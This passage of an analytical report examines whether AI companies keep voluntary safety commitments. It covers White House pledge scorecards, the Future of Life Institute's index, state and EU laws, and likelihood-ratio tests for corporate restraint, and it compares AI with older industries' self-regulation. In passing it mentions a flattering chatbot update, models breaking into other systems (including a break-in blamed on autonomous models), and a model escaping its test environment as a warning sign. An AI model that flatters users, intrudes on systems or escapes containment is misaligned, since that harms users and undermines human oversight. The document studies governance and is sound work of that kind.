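Regulators may also judge badly. Karnofsky's doubts about outside reviewers apply to governments too, and Sacks's worry about regulatory capture suggests that large companies would try to shape the rules in their favour. But a regulator with no revenue at stake would at least lack the seller's bias.

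The second approval would also add little if the regulator only read OpenAI's own test results, because it would then share the company's errors. GPT-6 Astra was better aligned in OpenAI's tests but attacked more often than its predecessors in the British institute's tests. This disagreement came to light because the institute ran its own tests.

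## Pledges to governments, scored by outsiders

Outsiders can also look for evidence that a company kept each of its promises. Promises to governments suit this check because many companies sign the same text and none can rewrite it alone. Two groups have graded AI companies this way, and governments have since tried to give the companies' promises more force.

### Eight promises to the White House

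In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have employees and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The text set no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies complied.

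In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. The researchers then scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

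The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four indicators. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. The other five companies averaged a little over 50% in that area.

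A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that a company had kept that part of its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke the promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights might help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, and some companies may not have built any that powerful. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

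A high score is hard to interpret too, because several indicators cover things companies do for commercial reasons. Even without a pledge, OpenAI would probably have described what its models can do, since that is how it sells them. The researchers also used a search tool to look for anything a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so conduct from the six months before the first signatures could earn points. Nobody had scored the same companies before they signed, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't show how much the pledge changed, if anything.

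Because the researchers excluded leaks and press reports, companies could influence their scores by choosing what to publish. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to protect children. A company could earn that point by publishing a list of safety measures, even if its managers privately refused to add parental controls, as internal messages from early 2024 suggest Meta's managers did.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as keeping them, suit the kind of business that signs them, and be publicly verifiable. They suggest, for example, that each company report after six months on what it has done, including whether the pledge changed its conduct.

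### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. One area is existential safety, which includes a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under human control. Seven outside reviewers read evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades:

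| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

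The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. The institute adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries stopped simultaneously on terms everyone could verify, and that none had offered to go first. The evidence predates OpenAI's decisions to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra in August and cancel its successor in September, so the grades don't reflect either decision.

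The reviewers also thought that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". In its advice to individual companies, it said that Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also said that xAI has published danger thresholds but has no procedure linking them to release decisions.

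A company can also keep its promises and still contribute to serious harm. The reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed many civilians. When asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

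### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long argued for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. In a statement the institute published with the grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel with these views will probably grade every company harshly, so an F partly reflects the reviewers' strict standards.

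The panel's views probably affect the ranking less than they affect the grades. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also placed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta near the top, though both projects reward companies for disclosing more.

Two of the indicators are harder to defend: one gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Neither measures whether a company's products are safe. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer, but also because their answers gave the reviewers more to credit.

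Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights. Its customers can adjust these models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. Mistral also sees a risk in "a handful of companies" deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

This complaint has some merit. One indicator covers protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users), which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But the institute's first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework and explain its governance, and a company that releases its weights can do both. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them if someone discovers a danger later.

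### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump signed a new agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

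Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
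- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The agreement creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Future scorers will therefore struggle, as Wang and colleagues did, to establish what the pledge changed.

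At least one signatory also helped to write the terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about the agreement at a White House state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) says that he then reportedly drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The signatories' supporters and critics disagree about how much the agreement settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

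The original text had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise, that the companies "will aim to have" the board committees meet by the same date. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work.

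Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but they mostly concern whether a team or an auditor exists. A company can meet its deadline for hiring an auditor and then give the auditor little access. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The company also chooses its auditor, and in the experiment described earlier, even an imaginary client swayed the accountants.

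Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that follows up on the agreement. One of his vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over its limits on military use. This could weaken oversight, because a company that wants government contracts may hesitate to annoy an official who influences them, and that official may not want to embarrass an important supplier.

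Outsiders will find it even harder to assess the federal government's separate scheme for vetting new models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that participation would be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only selected companies would see it, so outsiders could not score companies against it.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

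Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, so the binding rules come from American states and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company departs from its framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

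Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and carry it out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign, and following the code is one way to show that they are complying. A signatory that ignores its framework therefore gives the Commission grounds to investigate a breach of the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

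| Instrument | Does it make a company's own framework enforceable? | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | No | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None | None possible |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | None publicly known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | The state attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
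| EU AI Act and code of practice | Indirectly | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None publicly known |

SB 53 treats each form of override differently. A company that breaks its framework, or fails to apply it, can face a penalty if the attorney general finds out. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and explain it. Outsiders therefore no longer need an internet archive to notice such changes. Reinterpretation remains the easiest way to avoid a commitment, because a vague sentence can support several readings and a court would have to choose between them.

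The attorney general doesn't routinely inspect companies. The office depends on their reports, the incidents they must disclose, and employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report a danger. The law also leaves out most of the harms in the earlier cases. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not apply to a flattering chatbot, a scam advertisement or Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military.

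The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic earned revenue at that rate for a year, a European fine of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, enough to concern any board. But the European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

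Private lawsuits may matter more than California's fines. Duball describes a class action alleging that OpenAI violated the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury used an older kind of law to impose a $375 million penalty on Meta, far more than California's fines, for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

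### Whether legal force leads companies to promise less

If breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, a company has a reason to promise less. A company might gladly write "outside experts will test every model" on its website. If that sentence is enforceable, though, the company has to consider what happens if no suitable expert is available before a launch, and its lawyers will suggest "may test" instead. OpenAI's two safety frameworks fit this pattern, because the one written for California and Europe promises less outside testing than the older, voluntary one.

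There is little other evidence that laws have weakened companies' promises. In February 2025 Google made its safeguards depend on rivals' conduct, and OpenAI did the same in April, months before California passed SB 53. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave concerned its rivals and the pressure on its own judgements. California's fine is also too small to make a large effect likely. If a company thought it had a one in 20 chance of breaking a promise, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000. The European fines and the risk of lawsuits give its lawyers much better reasons for caution.

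The laws have also led companies to put more in writing. The Future of Life Institute found that as American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks. It thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some of them lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Companies seem to have met the demand for a framework without accepting much tighter limits on what they can do.

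A weaker promise that a court can enforce may still protect the public better than a stronger one that the company can drop when it becomes expensive. Legislators can also set a minimum, which limits how far companies can weaken their promises. The European code specifies many of the risks and procedures that a framework must cover, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its own approach. But officials who set detailed minimums have to write rules for models that don't exist yet, and companies' own frameworks have already gone wrong because they were written that way.

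## What evidence separates restraint from selective compliance

A scorecard or a court can sometimes show that a company kept a promise, but seldom why. The reason helps predict what the company will do next. If it kept the promise because doing so was cheap, it will probably break the promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Companies rarely publish their reasons, and people misjudge their own motives anyway, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what companies do.

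### How much a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of restraint only if a restrained company would be more likely to refuse than a selectively compliant one. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a restrained company would refuse, divided by the probability that a selectively compliant one would. An observer multiplies their earlier odds that the company is restrained by this ratio to get their new odds.

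Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be restrained or selectively compliant. The company then turns down a small contract that would break its usage policy. A restrained company might do this with probability 0.8, and a selectively compliant one with probability 0.4, since refusing gives up little revenue and looks good. The refusal is twice as likely if the company is restrained, so the observer's probability that it is restrained rises from 50% to 67%.

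If the contract is very large, even a sincere company will sometimes give way, so the probability of refusing might fall to 0.6 for a restrained company and 0.1 for a selectively compliant one. The ratio is now 6, and a refusal raises the probability of restraint to 86%. The expensive refusal is better evidence, even though restrained companies make it less often, because selectively compliant companies rarely make it.

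Publicity weakens this evidence. If a company expects a refusal to attract customers and recruits, refusing costs it less than the lost contract suggests, and a selectively compliant company becomes more likely to refuse. An expected law has a similar effect. A company that thinks legislators will ban a product next year gives up only one year's revenue by withdrawing it now, and can take credit for acting early. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence shrinks:

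| Type of refusal | Probability if restrained | Probability if selectively compliant | Likelihood ratio | Chance of restraint, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| Expensive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Expensive, with good publicity | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Expensive, with a law expected soon | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| Expensive, with both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |

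In practice a restrained company would also refuse somewhat more often as the cost fell, which would soften the drop a little.

The same figures apply to a company that gives way. Accepting the large contract lowers the probability of restraint from 50% to 31%, while accepting the small one lowers it to 25%. Giving way is therefore stronger evidence against restraint when refusing would have cost little. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began with a 10% probability of restraint would raise it to 40% after the expensive refusal, so two reasonable people can see the same refusal and still disagree.

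Several refusals are stronger evidence than one only if outsiders also know which requests the company accepted. Suppose a company receives 20 small requests that break its rules and publishes three refusals. At the probabilities above, a selectively compliant company would refuse at least three of the 20 more than 99% of the time. Both kinds of company could almost always produce such a list, so it barely helps outsiders tell them apart.

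### What makes a signal costly

CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It describes four ways in which a company or government can make its word expensive to break:

- It can tie its hands with a public commitment, so that breaking the commitment would be embarrassing.
- It can sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
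- It can accept costs that continue into the future, such as regular verification.
- It can pay up front for something that may later recover its cost, such as research into more interpretable models.

Public commitments have constrained AI companies only weakly. Google deleted its promise not to build weapons, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Both companies drew criticism, but neither seems to have suffered much commercially. Continuing costs are harder to fake. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its models uses extra computing power for as long as it runs, although OpenAI also needs the monitoring to keep those models from breaking into other people's systems. Costs that a company may recover are the weakest evidence of restraint, because a company that cared only about profit might pay them as an investment.

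### Eight tests

Besides cost, the following also help to separate the two explanations. Restraint predicts each of them better than selective compliance does, though the difference is much larger for some than for others.

1. *Net cost.* The company loses more by keeping the commitment than it gains in customers, recruits and avoided lawsuits. What its managers expected at the time matters more than how things turned out.
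2. *Prior rule.* The company stated the rule before the pressure came. Managers who write a rule afterwards can shape it to fit what they have already decided.
3. *Even treatment.* Reviewers apply the same standard to profitable and unprofitable products that carry similar risks.
4. *Unwatched conduct.* The company behaves the same way when it expects nobody outside to find out. Selective compliance predicts a difference almost by definition.
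5. *Rivals.* The company keeps its commitment after competitors abandon theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. Failing this test isn't conclusive, because a sincere company may decide that acting alone achieves nothing.
6. *Power to stop.* Reviewers can block a launch or a contract, and sometimes do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, found that most had set up no risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function with explicit responsibility for AI safety.
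7. *Revisions.* The company doesn't loosen a rule just as the rule is about to cost it something. The same paper found that some companies appeared to have weakened commitments over time without explaining why.
8. *Lobbying.* The company supports laws that would make its own promise compulsory. This is fairly weak evidence, since such laws also burden competitors.

The table applies these tests to the eight cases. "Yes" means the public evidence favours restraint, "no" means it favours selective compliance, and "part" means it points both ways or only weakly towards restraint. A question mark means too little evidence is public to judge, and a dash means the test doesn't apply.

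| Case | Net cost | Prior rule | Even treatment | Unwatched conduct | Rivals | Power to stop | Revisions | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure and the Israeli military | part | yes | ? | no | yes | ? | part | ? |
| Meta: chatbot rules and scam advertisements | no | part | no | no | ? | no | part | ? |
| OpenAI: the flattering update | part | yes | ? | no | – | no | part | ? |
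| Google: weapons and military work | part | yes | ? | part | no | part | no | ? |
| Anthropic: the promise to pause | no | yes | ? | part | no | part | no | part |
| Anthropic: the Pentagon's terms | yes | yes | ? | ? | yes | ? | part | ? |
| OpenAI: the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | part | yes | ? | part | yes | ? | part | ? |
| Sixteen companies: the White House pledges | ? | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | ? |

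Many of these entries are judgement calls. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI (over the flattering update) get "part" for revisions because they tightened their rules only after someone exposed a problem. Anthropic gets the same mark in the Pentagon case because it gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the talks but kept two.

It also doesn't make sense to rank companies by how many tests they pass, because some tests are much more informative than others and the tests overlap. For instance, refusing a contract that rivals have accepted often has a high net cost, so a company can pass two tests with one decision.

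### What the comparison shows

Having a rule in advance hardly distinguishes one case from another. Seven of the eight cases clearly had one, including the two in which the company later removed it. AI companies of every kind publish rules, so the likelihood ratio for publishing one is close to 1. A prior rule is useful mainly because it makes the other tests possible, such as checking for suspicious revisions.

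No case gets a clear "yes" in the column for unwatched conduct. Microsoft and Meta acted only after reporters exposed them, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model only after users complained. The best evidence of unwatched restraint is Google's quiet withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest, but Google also agreed to classified work that it can't observe. The column is probably biased against the companies, because employees are more likely to leak misconduct than good conduct.

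Companies kept their commitments despite rivals' defection in three cases and abandoned them in two. The three kept commitments each required a single decision about a customer or a product: Microsoft cut off an intelligence unit that could move to Amazon, Anthropic refused terms that OpenAI and xAI accepted, and OpenAI held back a model while its competitors kept releasing theirs. The two abandoned commitments were open-ended promises that would have kept costing money for as long as rivals ignored them. They also had much more time to fail. Google's ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months, and Anthropic's promise to pause almost two and a half years. Anthropic has held to its military limits for about nine months since Hegseth's ultimatum, and OpenAI had to hold back its model for only 50 days before it had a replacement.

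The Pentagon dispute is the only case with a clear net cost, since the threatened loss far exceeded the value of the contract. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week, so it is hard to describe the company as simply restrained or simply selective.

It may be more accurate to say that a company has a limit on how much money it will lose to keep each commitment. A refusal then shows that the loss the company expected was below that limit, and an override shows that it was above. The likelihood ratios above still work, but each applies to a particular commitment and a particular expected loss.

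The public record leaves 23 of the 64 entries unknown, and 14 of those are in the columns for even treatment and lobbying. The gap on even treatment is more serious because that test comes closest to measuring whether profit bends a company's judgement. Only Meta's record is good enough to apply it, because it includes internal documents in which staff weighed the revenue they would lose by removing scam advertisements. Those documents and the messages from New Mexico's lawsuit are also a large part of why Meta's row has the most "no" marks. If a court published the same kind of material from the other companies, their rows might look better or worse.

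### Lessons from older industries

Other industries have made voluntary promises for long enough that researchers can measure the results. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public opinion of the industry had collapsed. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce their waste but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

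*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and the researchers used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

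Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join the programme. Members didn't clean up faster than firms outside it, and in some of the models they improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year relative to comparable firms. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

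The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have cited its own falling pollution as evidence that Responsible Care worked, even though non-members were doing at least as well. Progress by companies that signed the White House pledges on AI is also hard to attribute to the pledges, because nobody scored companies that had not signed.

Joining Responsible Care was, if anything, evidence that a firm was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox think membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when both belong to the same program, and the worst firms gain most from that. The White House pledges don't seem to fit this pattern, since the leading developers signed first and scored best. But the Responsible Care case is a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence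 of restraint.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. Using statistical methods designed to account for firms choosing whether to join, it estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

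The trade association responded to its critics by requiring independent certification from 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, and its preliminary results showed no statistically significant effect on emissions. The certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they did not require any particular level of pollution. The deadlines in the White House's 2026 agreement on AI have a similar weakness.

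Outside checks can work much better than this. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have their emissions audited, and the factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent a second team to repeat some measurements without warning, and in the second year tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

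Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new one cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, and the plants faced heavy legal penalties, including closure, that most AI companies don't face.

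Firms that make promises also respond to monitoring. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China that were certified to international management standards. The companies chose how fully to comply based partly on whether their customers checked and whether they expected those customers to punish violations. Because all of them were certified, this is very direct evidence of selective compliance.

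Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep such promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to follow through. Close inspection thus seems to help voluntary promises work. The finding about threats suggests that pledges AI companies make when Congress is about to act may be less reliable.

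King and Lenox cite American nuclear power as a possible success for self-regulation. The industry's own body inspected members' plants and twice gave its assessment to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation as features of programmes that work.

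AI is harder to study than any of these industries. The researchers could test Responsible Care because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. No comparable record exists for flattery, fraud or surveillance, and outsiders learn about most AI harms only when someone investigates.

### Records that would settle more

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that published documents can't show whether companies do what they promise, and that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. Outsiders could learn much more from four kinds of internal record, although a company could game all of them.

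The first piece of evidence is the refusal rate, broken down by the revenue at stake. For each case, the company would record the expected revenue before the review began, then the reviewers' rating of the possible harm and the outcome. Suppose reviewers refuse 12% of small contracts with a given harm rating. If revenue doesn't affect their decisions, they should refuse about six of 50 large contracts with the same rating. They would refuse one or none by chance only about 1% of the time.

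A company could improve these figures by inflating the forecast revenue of projects it had already decided to reject, or by splitting a big contract into several small ones. Using dated forecasts from the finance department's records would make both harder. Reviewers under pressure may also give a large contract a lower harm rating than they otherwise would. This bias would be harder to spot, because it would enter before anyone counted the refusals and the comparison would still look fair.

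A log of each time a manager overruled a reviewer would show whether a company's experts have real power. Each entry would give the date, the objection, the manager who overruled it and the reason. The company could publish yearly totals and let an independent auditor read the entries. Such a log would have helped resolve the disagreement between OpenAI and employees over how specific the internal warnings about its flattering update were.

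But a log gives people a strong incentive to keep objections out of it. Managers can ask a reviewer to "talk it through" before writing anything down, and lawyers may advise staff to say less, since a family suing the company could use the entries as evidence. A total of zero might mean that managers always listen or that reviewers have stopped objecting. An anonymous survey of the reviewers, run by someone outside the company, would help show which is true.

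Companies could also ask reviewers to forecast harm and then check the forecasts. Before a launch, reviewers would estimate the chance of specific events, such as a regulator finding within a year that the product had endangered children, and file the estimates with an outsider. If they gave such an event a 5% chance for each of 100 launches, about five should occur. If 15 did, the reviewers were almost certainly too optimistic. Comparing the errors on profitable and unprofitable products would give the first direct estimate of how strongly money biases judgement inside an AI company. The evidence so far comes from experiments with students, auditors and paid volunteers.

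A company can't easily game this by making its forecasts more pessimistic, because a pessimistic forecast is a reason not to launch. It could more easily choose vague questions or leave out slow, scattered harms that nobody will measure, so outsiders should choose at least some of the questions and collect the results. Catastrophes are too rare to check forecasts against, so reviewers would have to predict warning signs instead, such as a model escaping its test environment.

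Blind second reviews would be the best check on the reviewers. Outsiders would receive a random sample of past cases, without the expected revenue, the customer's name or the original decision, and decide each one again. This check wouldn't require anyone to know the right answers. If the outsiders objected much more often to approvals with high expected revenue than to other approvals, that would suggest revenue had influenced the original reviewers.

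The sample would need to be fairly large. In Gujarat, each audit reading had a 20% chance of being measured again. Sampling Microsoft's 450 sensitive uses cases a year at that rate would give outsiders 90 files to review. If they rejected 18 of the 45 approvals with the most revenue and nine of the 45 with the least, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Smaller companies would need to combine several years of cases.

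The weak point of a blind review is that the company writes the file. In the Azure case, headquarters seems to have lacked facts that its engineers in Israel knew, and a second reader of the same papers would probably have missed them too. Outsiders would therefore need the right to question staff. Some customers are also impossible to disguise, since few organisations other than armies want to command drone swarms. And a company that picks its own second reviewers can pick lenient ones, which is why the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund.

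Wang and colleagues think that companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. That may be true of much routine information, but refusal rates and overruled objections could badly embarrass a company, which also makes them informative. A selectively compliant company would have more to lose by opening its records, so volunteering to open them would be evidence of restraint. A company could still weaken that evidence by publishing only after a good year, unless it had promised beforehand to publish every year.
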